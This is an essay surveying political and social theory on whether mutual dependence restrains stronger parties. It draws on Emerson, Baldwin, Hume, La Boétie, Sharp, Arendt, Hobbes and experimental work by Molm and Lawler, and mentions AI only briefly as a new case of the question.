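# Mutual dependence as a restraint on the powerful

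## Dependence, force and leverage

Two parties are mutually dependent when each would lose something if the other stopped providing it. They often differ greatly in strength, as when a landowner needs field hands or a government needs taxpayers. Writers on politics have long asked whether this dependence makes the stronger side behave better.

In 1914 the English writer Norman Angell told a story about two men in a leaky boat, far from shore in a heavy sea. One rows, the other bails, and if either stops they both drown. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder. The bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that neither man could use force against the other, and that in general force works less well the more two parties depend on each other. The political scientist David Baldwin retells the story in *Interdependence and power* (1980)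 and calls the general claim plausible and testable, but leaves open whether it is true.

The ability to hit back usually protects people from each other. In Angell's boat it hardly matters, and the bailer's reply would hold even if the rower were twice his size. But the reply depends on the details of the example. Nobody else on board can bail, and the rower cannot put down his oars to beat the bailer into working. If there were a pump, or a third man with a whip, the reply would lose most of its force. How far, then, can dependence on others replace equal strength as a restraint on the powerful, and what happens to that restraint once the powerful find a substitute for the people they need? People have faced these questions with chiefs, masters and states. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, because AI systems rely on human work, on infrastructure that people run and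 on public acceptance, and may come to rely on them less.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Most later work on the subject starts from *Power-Dependence Relations*, a short paper by the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962). Emerson argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person, as height does. The same man dominates one acquaintance and defers to another, so calling him powerful means little without saying over whom.

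Emerson defined two quantities. The dependence of A on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. He then set the one equal to the other:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Someone building a house depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders will serve him. The lender's power over him equals that dependence. Emerson specified only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence, and left how the two combine to be settled by observation.

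Baldwin combines both ingredients by defining dependence as the opportunity cost of ending the relation, meaning what a party would lose if the other stopped providing something, given the best it could get elsewhere. He credits the economist Albert Hirschman with seeing that a country's gains from trade and its dependence on trade are the same quantity. If A stops dealing with B, B loses whatever it gained from the relation. A person with ten drugstores within walking distance depends on none of them, however much medicine he buys. Baldwin also warns against saying that a party has "no alternative", because there is always one, and what matters is how much the party would lose by taking it.

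Power in this sense is a potential, and it can affect behavior without anyone using it. Baldwin suggests that if Japan relied on Saudi Arabia for oil, it might shift its position on the Arab-Israeli dispute before any Saudi official asked. This makes the evidence hard to interpret. A strong party that holds back because it needs a weaker one may never receive a threat or a demand, so an observer could mistake its restraint for kindness or habit.

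Emerson explained how relations go out of balance with three children. A and B are each other's only playmates, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A now needs B less. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, though neither child need understand why, and though B is just as good a playmate as before. From here balance can return in four ways:

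1. B comes to want less of what A provides, for instance by losing interest in playing with others.
2. B finds another source, by making friends with C or with some new child.
3. A comes to want more of what B provides. Usually this happens because the weaker side gives the stronger one status. Prestige costs the giver little, and many people prize it.
4. A loses its alternatives because the weaker parties combine. B and C agree to deal with A as one, and A can no longer turn from one to the other. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for this.

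He distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the stronger party's demands stop hurting. His examples include the submissiveness that people in low castes may learn. Cost reduction makes the relation calmer but no less unequal, so the weaker party is no better able to refuse the next demand. Calm is therefore poor evidence that anything restrains the stronger party.

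Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage, and using it provokes one of the four responses. He said less about the stronger side's opposing move to each response. A can look for still more playmates, keep B from meeting C, or make itself harder to do without. A theory of what tends to restore balance does little to predict who wins when one side tries to restore it and the other tries to prevent it.

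### How much need there is, and how it divides

Emerson's equations give two measures of a relation. The difference between the two parties' dependence on each other is the power advantage, or power imbalance, and the average is what he called cohesion. Cohesion can be high even when the advantage is zero. Emerson compared Leopold and Loeb, two students who committed a notorious murder together in 1924, with a pair of casual friends. Both relations are balanced, but each of the murderers had a profound hold over the other.

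Business researchers later combined mutual dependence and power imbalance under the word "interdependence". *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) separated them again. Mutual dependence is the sum of the two parties' dependence on each other, and power imbalance is the gap between the two. If two firms each depend on the other at 5 on some scale, the sum is 10 and the imbalance is 0. If one firm's dependence is 9 and the other's is 1, the sum is still 10 but the imbalance is 8. Calling both pairs "highly interdependent" hides the difference that matters most to the more dependent firm.

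Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers and acquisitions across industries among American public companies between 1985 and 2000. Merging is one way for a firm to secure a supplier or customer it cannot do without. They found that mutual dependence drove mergers, while power imbalance hindered them. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise the reasoning, either condition gives a firm a motive to absorb the partner that constrains it, but a weaker firm has to overcome the stronger one's resistance, which is easier when the stronger firm also needs the weaker one.

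That is good evidence that the two measures behave differently, and that a stronger company makes concessions when it badly needs the other company. It is weaker evidence about fair treatment. Companies merge under laws that forbid them to seize a supplier's factory by force. A merger also ends the dependence between two firms by combining them, so it does not show how a strong party treats a weak one that stays separate.

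Size can also weaken a buyer's position. *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations*, by Inderst and Montez, models several buyers and sellers who bargain in pairs and can shift trade to their other partners when a negotiation fails. In the model, a large buyer pays less per unit than a small one when buyers have enough bargaining power in the separate negotiations, but more when they have little. The seller depends heavily on a large buyer, but that buyer also has a lot of supply to replace if talks break down.

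Adding and subtracting dependence in this way assumes that both parties' needs can be measured in the same units, and Baldwin doubts that they can. Economists can use money to compare a loss of oil with a loss of wheat, but politics has no such common measure. He wants every claim about dependence to specify who depends on whom and for what. For example, the United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil, but not for progress in arms talks with Moscow. The objection is sound, and it means that "total dependence" outside commerce is usually a judgement of more or less. Extreme cases can still be compared, since the men in the boat clearly need each other more than two strangers on a beach do.

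### Taking by force and withholding help

Emerson's scheme has a gap that bears directly on the question. He remarks in a footnote that his idea of dependence is broad enough to cover most if not all of the forms of power that others had listed. If dependence is that broad, a robbery victim "depends" on the robber to stay alive, and the scheme does not distinguish need from fear.

In *Beyond Dominance* (2002), the primatologist Rebecca Lewis divided power among animals more cleanly, into dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and leverage, which rests on having something that another wants and cannot take by force. A large monkey can drive a small one off a fruit but cannot so easily force it to give support in a fight. The physically weaker animal can therefore have leverage, and two animals can have different kinds of power over each other at the same time.

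A sceptic can still object that leverage is only a form of fear. A chief who treats his followers well because they might otherwise leave is afraid of something, even if it is an empty village rather than a spear. Several well-known writers on power have reasoned this way. Baldwin's earlier essay, *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, sets out the argument. Whether a man is promised $100 for complying or threatened with the loss of $100 for refusing, refusal costs him $100. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that threats and promises were names for different aspects of the same tactic.

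Baldwin's answer depends on the recipient's baseline, which is what he expected when the other party set out to influence him. A reward leaves him better off than that baseline, and a punishment leaves him worse off. Withholding a reward is therefore a punishment only if he already expected the reward. An employer who makes a bonus conditional on hard work is threatening his staff if he speaks the day before the customary Christmas bonus, but making them an offer if he speaks the day after they have received it. Baldwin notes that in ordinary speech people distinguish between offering to pull a thorn out of someone's foot and threatening to stick one in.

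A stronger party, however, can change what a weaker one expects. Schelling discussed a man who tips a boat and offers to stop if his companion will row. Baldwin reads this as a punishment that lowers the companion's baseline, followed by a promise that looks attractive only from that lower baseline. In a later article, *Power and Social Exchange*, he writes that hijacking victims may, given enough time, come to expect to die, and that some have thanked their captors for sparing them. If expectations set the baseline, then a day without a beating counts as a gift to a slave, and a slaveholder who has always had free labour is punished when the slaves stop working.

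A steadier baseline for judging what restrains the powerful is what each party would have if the other were absent. Withholding help leaves the other party at that baseline, while inflicting harm puts it lower. Baldwin's best example fits this reading well. A robber says "Your money or your life," and a doctor says much the same to a patient who will die without an expensive operation. The robber has dominance because his victim would have kept both if he had never appeared, whereas the doctor has leverage because the patient would have died without him.

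The difference between force and leverage does not depend on how much harm is done. Refusing to sell medicine is leverage even though it can kill, and a slap is force even though it heals in an hour. The distinction is not always easy to draw. Someone who fences off every well in a district and then sells water is using force, although each sale on its own looks like trade.

The sceptic is half right, because the prospect of a loss moves the strong party in both cases. But the two restraints fail under different conditions. The threat of harm can hold back a strong party that needs nothing from the weak one, whereas the threat to withhold help works only while the strong party needs that help and can neither get it elsewhere nor take it.

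The strong party's choice between rewards and threats also matters. Baldwin observes that a promise burdens the party making it most when it succeeds and must be honoured, whereas a threat does so when it fails and must be carried out. A strong party that expects obedience therefore has a standing reason to prefer threats. But he also hypothesizes, drawing on earlier research, that threats gradually breed resistance, spoil cooperation on other matters and make the other side less willing to help in future. The size of these effects surely varies a good deal from case to case. They matter most when the strong party wants help for years and cannot easily check whether it is getting a full effort.

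### What the strong would give for willing help

An invented example puts these pieces together. Say that the willing help of a weak party is worth *v* to a strong one. If the strong party used force it would get *f*, after subtracting the costs of guards, sabotage and sullen work. If it turned to a replacement, another person or a machine, it would get *r*, again after costs. It could also go without and get nothing. The most it would give up for willing help is what that help adds to the best of the other three:

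v − max(f, r, 0)

Let *v* be 100, *f* 30 and *r* 20. Force is then the strong party's best alternative to willing help, so it would concede up to 70 to get that help. The table changes one or two things at a time.

| Situation | Willing help | Force | Replacement | Most the strong party would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| A good replacement appears | 100 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
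| Forcing becomes easy | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Forcing is easy, but the weak can do an expected 40 of harm when forced | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| The same, and a good replacement appears | 100 | 50 | 90 | 10 |

In the first row the strong party's dependence is 80, since it would fall from 100 to 20 if the weak stopped helping and it had to use the replacement. In the third row its dependence is still 80, but the most it would concede has dropped from 70 to 10, because it can now take most of what it needs by force. Once force works, dependence no longer gives the weak matching leverage, which is how masters could need forced labour badly and pay next to nothing for it. Raising *v* does not help the weak either if *f* rises along with it.

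In the fourth row, the weak are protected by both fear and need. They cannot win a fight, but they can make forcing them harmful to the strong party, and this restores much of what their usefulness alone would have earned them. In the last row, the same capacity for harm does not help them, because they inflict harm only when forced, and the strong party now sets them aside instead. They would also need to be able to do harm when discarded, which is a different and more hostile kind of power. Experimenters have created a replacement among vervet monkeys by giving a group that had relied on one provider of food a second one.

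These figures are ceilings. The least the weak will accept is their outside option, the best they can do if the relationship ends. As Baldwin says of ordinary buying and selling, a deal needs the buyer's highest price to overlap with the seller's lowest. If the weak party could get 15 elsewhere, then in the first row any terms between 15 and 70 would suit both sides. Where they settle depends on patience, information and how united the weak are. By the "principle of least interest", the side that seems to care less about the deal also tends to do better. When the ceiling falls to 10, there is no overlap, and the strong party stops bargaining and either brings in the replacement or forces the weak to work. So as replacements gradually improve, the relationship can end once the ceiling falls below the outside option, even if terms have not gradually worsened.

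Force can also reduce the least that weaker people will accept. If a strong party can catch people who run away, their outside option is only what they would get after being caught, so they may "agree" to terms that give them very little.

### Exit and legitimacy

Exit means leaving a leader, an employer or a group instead of fighting or obeying. It requires no weapons, and a good outside option makes it credible. In Emerson's analysis, the members a group values most are often those other groups would welcome, so they depend on the group least and will be the first to leave. In his illustration, the group's dependence on its best member is 5, while that member's dependence on the group is 1. The group closes the gap by giving the member status until his dependence also reaches 5. The least valued member, on whom the group's dependence is 1, gets no such treatment and restores the balance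 only by caring less about belonging. Concessions therefore go mainly to those who could most easily leave, and least to people with nowhere to go, who are often the ones who most need protection.

Leaving is a realistic option in business. *Resource Dependence Dynamics*, a study of advertising agencies, predicted that when two agencies merge, the clients they share will withdraw, depending partly on what alternatives those clients have. The data showed that mergers did set off reactions. An agency that gains strength over its clients by merging therefore risks losing some of them, though moving an advertising account is far easier than moving a family out of a chief's territory.

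Legitimacy is people's belief that a power has the right to be obeyed, and it makes obedience easier to obtain. Emerson explained it as a coalition's support for whoever gives the order. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean ordered the same professor to polish his private car, the faculty would side with the professor. The dean has real authority, but only as far as his colleagues support it. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that those in charge justify their rule by attaching it to sacred symbols or the will of the people. Emerson replied that the process is the same either way, since the symbols matter only because they rally collective support against anyone who challenges the ruler. But a ruler who can manufacture the belief is less limited by his coalition than the dean is by the faculty.

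In the terms of the example above, legitimacy lowers the cost of force. Baldwin points out that governments can enforce their laws with threats only because most people will obey anyway, which leaves few to punish. A state that lost that general willingness would have to watch and punish nearly everyone, and its *f* would collapse. Even a ruler who relies on fear therefore needs most people to obey willingly, because securing obedience through fear alone is very expensive, at least as long as the guards and tax collectors are human.

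## The case that the strong are restrained by what they need from others

The idea that even a feared ruler needs willing helpers is centuries older than Emerson's equations. Its most famous statement is the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which the Frenchman Étienne de La Boétie wrote as a young man in about 1548. La Boétie asks how a tyrant, who is one man and often a feeble one, can watch and beat a whole people. He answers that the people do it for him, as his spies, soldiers and tax collectors. If enough of them stop serving, he loses his power without anyone having to kill or even fight him.

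La Boétie's argument goes further than the bailer's reply in Angell's boat. A third man with a whip would have defeated that reply, but in La Boétie's account the tyrant needs the man with the whip too.

La Boétie also thought that how well people serve depends on what they hope to gain from it. He asks his readers to imagine a battle between two armies of fifty thousand men, one defending its freedom and the other trying to take it away, and to guess which will win. If the defenders do fight harder, a ruler who offers his soldiers nothing they value gets soldiers who fight poorly, so he has a reason to offer more.

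La Boétie gives two reasons why people go on serving a tyrant. The first is custom. He compares people born under tyranny to people born during a long night, who do not miss a sun they have never heard of. The second is that tyranny pays some people well. In the last part of the essay he describes a handful of men close to the tyrant, several hundred who profit under them, and several thousand more under those. Political scientists have since built formal models of rulers who buy support in this way. The tyrant does make concessions to the people he needs, but those people are the few thousand who keep everyone else in line, and he pays for the concessions with what he takes from everyone else.

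### The sources of a ruler's power

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, turned La Boétie's idea into a theory. In writings excerpted by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), he begins by observing that a ruler's own body and mind hold no more power than anyone else's, a point he thinks people often miss because it is so elementary. He concludes that the power to rule must come from outside the ruler, and that it should be possible to find out where.

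Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, traces it to six sources:

1. Authority, or how far subjects accept the ruler's right to command.
2. Human resources: how many people obey and help, and how they organise.
3. The skills and knowledge of those people.
4. Intangible factors, such as habits and beliefs that favour obedience.
5. Material resources.
6. Sanctions, meaning the punishments at the ruler's disposal.

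Sharp argues that all six depend on cooperation. He includes the last, punishment, because police forces, courts and prisons need staff who turn up and follow orders. Many people would leave it off the list, since rulers seem to fall back on punishment when cooperation fails.

A ruler can easily replace one clerk who stays at home. Sharp therefore stresses "loci of power", the groups and institutions scattered through a society. Brian Martin explains in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that these can counterbalance the ruler, especially when there are many of them and they are widely spread. They are already coalitions, which Emerson saw as one way for weaker parties to restore balance.

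Sharp complains that people assume dictators are nearly all-powerful, and that when unarmed movements defeat one, they look for explanations that preserve this assumption (Oxford University Press, 2011). His complaint is fair, but dictators have also outlasted many strikes and boycotts, and a list of everything a ruler depends on does not show how much he would lose if a particular group stopped cooperating. The theory needs to explain whose cooperation matters most.

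### Subjects and guards

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume finds it surprising that the many submit so easily to the few. The many could overpower the few, so "Force is always on the side of the governed", and the governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he means more than approval. A subject may think that the ruler has a right to power, that the government upholds rightful property, or just that it serves people about as well as any other they could easily set up.

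Hume argues that fear cannot be the original source of obedience to a tyrant. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, so anyone who fears him really fears the people who would carry out his orders. His further power rests on people's own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". The second possibility weakens the restraint a good deal, though Hume does not dwell on it. Every soldier in a regiment may despise the emperor and still obey, because each expects the others to obey. The emperor then depends on his soldiers as a body but does not have to please any of them, as long as they cannot find out what the others think.

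Hume accepts that rulers can mistreat people whose support they don't need. The sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome, he writes, might drive his "harmless subjects, like brute beasts", against their wishes, but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". The mamluks were soldiers whom Egypt's rulers had acquired as slaves, so a sultan had to win over even men he had bought, once they were armed. Hume similarly writes that belief in a government's usefulness keeps it secure if that belief prevails among the public at large, "or among those who have the force in their hands".

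Rome needed its farmers at least as much as its guards, because an army cannot last long without grain. But the emperor could send soldiers to make farmers hand over their grain. If the soldiers refused, he would need other soldiers to make them obey, and perhaps others to force those. However long the chain, it ends with people who force others without being forced themselves, so no ruler can rely on force alone to make people use force for him.

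That is the best reason to think that need restrains the strong, because it applies even to the cruellest ruler. It is also much narrower than La Boétie's claim about a whole people. Need may protect only those whose help the ruler needs and cannot take by force. Everyone else depends on whether the guards care what happens to them. Guards from the same villages as the farmers may refuse to attack them, but Egypt's rulers bought their mamluks abroad, as boys without families in the country they would help to control.

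The favours guards received are mixed evidence. Praetorians killed several emperors and put others on the throne, so an emperor who paid them well may have been paying them not to turn on him as much as to serve him.

### Arendt's exception

The political theorist Hannah Arendt made the need for willing enforcers part of a general account of government. In *On Violence* (1969), she defines power, unusually, as people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on implements, and a few people with good enough weapons can use it against many. Arendt calls power the essence of all government and violence only a means to an end. Her "violence" is close to dominance as Lewis defines it, and her "power" resembles the backing of colleagues that lets Emerson's dean give orders.

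Arendt writes that no government has ever rested exclusively on the means of violence. Even a totalitarian ruler whose chief instrument is torture needs secret police and a network of informers. This is plausible, and partly true by definition, since police who act together already have power in her sense. But this dependence does little to protect the people they torture, since a loyal apparatus made up of a fraction of the population may be all the "power" a very violent government needs.

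Arendt names robot soldiers as one thing that could overturn the rule. They would eliminate the human factor and might permit "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased. An earlier version of the essay, *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), already cites a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years, alongside warnings that biological weapons could let small groups upset the strategic balance. Arendt thought that old truths about violence no longer applied, including Friedrich Engels's view that political power loses, despite its weapons, when it contradicts a country's economic development.

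The forecast had the date wrong, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the date. Robot soldiers would enforce orders without anyone having to persuade them, so Hume's argument would no longer protect even the guards. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* describes perfectly obedient robots as the only thing that could overcome governors' basic dependence on their citizens' support. This is slightly too strong, because robots that could only fight would grow no food. The ruler would still depend on farmers, though he could now force them to work without any willing human help. He would also depend on the people who built and repaired the robots, and they would have the leverage the guards once had for as long as he had no other way to get that work done.

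### A stake in someone else's welfare

Hume's emperor treats his guards well because he has worked out that he must. Evolutionary biologists have proposed that dependence can also shape how much one individual cares about another in the first place. Gilbert Roberts set out the arithmetic in *Cooperation through interdependence* (2005). Suppose an individual gains *s* units of fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, for every unit that its partner gains. Roberts calls *s* its stake in the partner. If helping gives the partner a benefit *b* and costs the helper *c*, the helper's own fitness changes by *s* × *b* − *c*. Helping therefore pays when

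*s* × *b* > *c*

Suppose a hunter has some meat worth 3 to him and 10 to a hungry partner. If his stake in the partner is 0.4, he gets back 0.4 × 10 = 4 by sharing it, for a net gain of 1. If his stake is 0.2, he gets back only 2 and loses 1. The break-even stake is 0.3. The rule has the same form as the one biologists use for helping relatives, with the stake in place of kinship, and it doesn't require the partner to return the favour. It doesn't depend on strength either, so a hunter with a stake above 0.3 does better to feed his partner even if he could easily kill him.

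The easier a partner is to replace, the lower the stake in his survival. Suppose the hunter with a stake of 0.4 learns that if his partner starved, he would have an even chance of finding another just as good. His stake would fall to about 0.2, and he would no longer benefit from sharing, even though his partner hunts as well as before.

The same calculation applies to taking, which is closer to what people fear from the strong. If the hunter could seize meat worth 3 to him and 10 to his partner, a stake of 0.4 would make the theft a net loss of 1. But if the meat were worth 10 to each of them, he would gain 10 and lose 4 through his partner's hunger, for a net gain of 6. At that stake, taking leaves him worse off only when his partner loses more than two and a half times what he gains, so this kind of dependence discourages waste and cruelty more reliably than it discourages efficient exploitation.

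*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) puts interdependence at the centre of its account of human origins. In the first step it describes, early humans came to depend on finding food together to survive, so each had a direct interest in the well-being of the others, and people avoided partners who cheated. In the second step, competition between groups extended these habits from partners to the whole group, which developed shared norms and institutions.

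If Tomasello and colleagues are right, concern for useful partners is a deep part of human psychology and may persist even when self-interest alone would not justify it. But their hypothesis is about a past that nobody can observe, and it relies on more than need to restrain the strong. People can avoid cheaters only if they have a choice of partners, so the weak could leave as well as make themselves useful. Early foragers were also probably much closer to each other in strength than a sultan and a peasant.

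The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, building on work by Sarah Hrdy, argues instead that the key was infants competing for the care of several adults. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to combine the two accounts, giving shared child care an early role and collaboration among adults a later one. The dispute matters here because infants are about as weak as anyone can be, and adults don't feed them in exchange for work. To the extent that Hawkes is right, some of people's gentleness towards the weak doesn't come from mutual need.

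### Punishing a partner one needs

Outside a laboratory, people who need each other can often also hurt each other, so it is hard to tell whether need or fear restrains them. The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years on experiments that varied the power to reward and the power to punish separately. *An experimental setting for studying power in exchange relations* (Molm, 1997) describes undergraduates who sat alone in small rooms and used computers to give other students small sums of money or take small sums away. They didn't negotiate, and dealing with one partner meant passing over another. A student could be in a weak position for earning rewards and still have the means to punish.

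Emerson had assumed that people with a power advantage would use it. In *The structural determination of power use*, Molm found that this held for rewards but not for punishment, which students in every position seldom used. Part of the reason is that someone with several partners withholds rewards from one simply by dealing with another, but has to decide to punish. That difference alone could not explain how rarely the students punished. Molm's *Dependence and risk* reports that even students with a strong incentive to punish did so very rarely, and that punishment always declined before it could influence the partner. Her *The effects of coercion* attributes the restraint to fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness.

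Depending on a partner makes people less willing to punish, at least when small sums of money are at stake. The students with the most reason to coerce were those who got little from the exchange of rewards, and they held back partly because they risked losing what they had. Dependence restrains the needier side most, and a ruler with a hundred would-be servants is usually the less needy side, so the finding offers the weak less protection than it first seems to.

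Fear of retaliation also restrained the students. When Molm removed that risk, they used coercion more and it worked better, although their partners' rewards were still worth having.

Edward Lawler, another American sociologist, and his colleagues studied open bargaining. *Power Processes in Bargaining* (Lawler, 1992) reviews experiments in which two people, each representing an imaginary group, exchanged offers over several rounds without knowing what a deal was worth to the other. The experimenters varied dependence by changing how good an agreement each could expect from someone else. They varied the power to punish by changing how much of the other side's resources a bargainer could destroy, for example 10% or 90%.

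In the results Lawler gives, bargainers reached agreement 75% and 63% of the time when both sides had poor alternatives, compared with 13% and 19% when both had good ones. People who needed each other also made larger concessions. This is a big effect, but it comes from only one of the two ingredients of dependence, the quality of the alternatives. When the experimenters raised the other, the value of what was at stake, bargainers tended to fight harder against the other side's hold over them, for instance by conceding less.

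Theorists disagreed about whether two parties fight more or less when each can punish the other. In a game by Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, players ran rival trucking companies, and giving them the means to block each other led to spirals of punishment. This suggests that parties with more power to punish will fight more. Deterrence theory predicts that they will fight less, because each fears retaliation and expects fewer attacks. Lawler, Ford and Blegen tested both predictions in two experiments, reported in *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (1988), and the results supported deterrence. Equally powerful parties punished each other less when they could do more harm, though in one study the effect appeared mainly in the later rounds, after people had experienced punishment.

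Unequal power to punish produced more damage, and the weaker side inflicted it about as often as the stronger. Lawler attributes this to the stronger side worrying less about retaliation and the weaker side lashing out because it expects an attack. He limits this explanation to cases where the weaker side can do significant harm. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, note that several laboratory studies find that aggression or the capacity for it deters attack, but that the evidence as a whole is mixed.

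These experiments cannot show whether need or fear restrains the strong more, because Lawler's group mostly measured dependence by its effect on agreements and concessions, and power to punish by its effect on damage done. Experiments that varied both suggest that they reinforce each other. Agreement was more likely when the two sides depended on each other equally, had equal power to punish, and needed each other a great deal. Lawler largely did not test the hardest case for the view that need is enough, in which a strong party faces one that is useful but harmless. His experiments also used punishments mild enough to repeat, and he warns against applying the results to arms races.

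Lawler cites a point from Emerson's later work on how need might limit punishment. Suppose a worker gets 10 from an employer and could get 6 elsewhere. The employer can make the worker worse off by up to 4 before the worker would do better to leave. In Emerson's phrase, "to use power is to lose it". If the worker could get only 1 elsewhere, the employer could go up to 9. Poor alternatives on both sides make agreement more likely, but a weak party's poor alternatives also expose it to worse treatment. The limit disappears if the employer can stop the worker from leaving.

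The students Molm studied in *A theory of coercion in social exchange* could neither change the structure of their relations nor avoid a partner's rewards and punishments. People elsewhere can try to do both. Lawler distinguishes using power, for example by threatening to leave, from changing it, for example by building up other relationships. He expects parties with recurring conflicts to keep trying to improve their position, even when they start with equal power. If each makes itself more useful to the other, their mutual dependence grows and disputes become easier to settle. If each looks for other suppliers instead, they need each other less and are under less pressure to settle.

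## The case that need alone does not restrain the strong

In most of the human cases so far, the weaker side could do some damage. The mamluks had swords, and even the bailer in Angell's boat could have attacked the rower in his sleep. Perhaps only fear restrained the strong, and being useful does not protect people who cannot hit back. A different objection is that people come under others' control by needing them. Someone who accepts the first objection will want the weak to arm themselves, while someone who accepts the second will want them to depend less on others, for example by growing their own food.

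### Strong enough to kill

Thomas Hobbes gave the objection about fear its classic basis in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, he argues that people are roughly equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He accepts that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that nobody is strong enough to be safe, and he reminds doubters that they lock their doors at night.

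If Hobbes is right, even a landowner who seems to treat his cook well because he needs her cooking may do so out of fear that she could poison him.

Hobbes does not think that the power to kill makes people behave well. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows the other may attack, so the most reasonable protection is to strike first and master everyone he can, until nobody left can endanger him. The result is war, or constant readiness for it, unless some common power keeps them all in awe. Hobbes lists the fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace, along with the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of getting one by work. Much of the work he says war prevents, such as shipping and constructing large buildings, requires many people.

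His claim also applies better to individuals than to organisations. A cook can poison a landowner, but the estate then passes to the heir. Secret killing achieves little against a large organisation, so the weak have to join together, which is harder to arrange.

### Creatures that cannot resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thinks common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and our kindness would be the only check on us.

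Hume's own examples show that that check may be weak. He says that humans already stand in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The Indians could fight back, and often did. So the strong may drop their restraint merely because they believe that the weak cannot resist.

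Hume's thought experiment seems to show that without resistance there is no justice. But Hume also assumes that we can get everything we want from the creatures by giving orders. They must obey us completely and instantly give up whatever we covet. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that because the creatures are rational, they can obey, hand over possessions and resent their position, even though they stand outside society proper. Hume does not consider the case where we want something from them that orders cannot produce.

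Suppose the creatures can hear from a bridge's creaking whether it is about to fail. We can force one to stand on a bridge, but we cannot force it to listen carefully. A frightened creature will give whatever answer gets it off the bridge soonest, and we will learn of any mistake only when the bridge falls. If willing listening is worth 100 to us and forced listening 20, and no instrument does better than forced listening, we would give up to 80 in return for the creatures' willing help. We would therefore have a reason to treat them well even though they could not hurt any of us.

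A defender of Hume could answer that a creature that listens badly on purpose is resisting, and that we feel its resentment when a bridge falls as a result. Hume's description would then exclude my listeners, because his creatures are incapable of all resistance. But if resistance includes doing a job badly, his creatures have neither force nor leverage, so their fate is no evidence about weak parties that do have leverage. If resistance includes only violence, his conclusion does not hold for creatures whose willing help we need.

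On Hume's theory, treating the listeners well could be a matter of justice and not only of good management. Hume thinks that rules of property get their authority from being useful, and that people should securely own what they make because this encourages them to work. If we wanted careful work from the listeners, we would have the same reason to let them own things. He also writes that justice extends to more people as separate societies find it convenient to deal with one another. But a right based on usefulness is only as secure as that usefulness. If someone invented an instrument that listened better, the listeners would have to rely on any habit we had formed of respecting their property, or any fondness we had for them.

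Hume does not think the power to do harm is enough either. He imagines people who could each survive, and even reproduce, entirely alone. They could presumably still injure one another, yet he expects no justice among them, because restraint would serve no purpose. His conclusion is hasty, since two dangerous hermits who share a spring would both gain from a truce. Still, Hume's justice requires both that people have something to gain from each other and that they can make their resentment felt, and the objection that only resistance matters drops the first condition.

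### Throwing stones

The biologist Paul Bingham traces human cooperation to the power to harm. In *Human uniqueness* (1999), he argues that early humans became unlike any other animal when they learned to throw and club well enough to kill or injure one another from a distance. A group could then share the burden of punishing someone who would not cooperate, which made it much lighter for each individual. In Bingham's theory, such group enforcement began about two million years ago and was both necessary and sufficient for large-scale cooperation among people who were not close relatives.

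A hypothetical example shows why distance matters. Suppose a bully does one unit of harm a minute to whoever fights him, and one person fighting by hand needs ten minutes to subdue him. That person suffers ten units of harm. If ten people can throw stones at him at once, they might subdue him in one minute. He then does only one unit of harm in all, so each thrower suffers a tenth of a unit on average, a hundredth of what the lone fighter suffered. Ten people wrestling him would do much worse, because they would get in each other's way and those in front would take most of the blows.

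If this is right, humans could control strong individuals at little risk to themselves long before they had laws. The anthropologists Christopher Boehm and James Woodburn report that some hunter-gatherers still control would-be leaders this way. But "necessary and sufficient" is a very strong claim about events that left few traces. Tomasello and colleagues start instead from the need for partners in finding food, and the ability to throw does not settle which came first. Throwing also favours whichever side has more people willing to throw, rather than the weak in particular, so ten armed guards facing one farmer have the same advantage as ten foragers facing a bully.

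The reply to the objection begins with the throwers, who have to want to join in, as Hume's praetorians did. Anyone who relies on them for force therefore still needs their cooperation.

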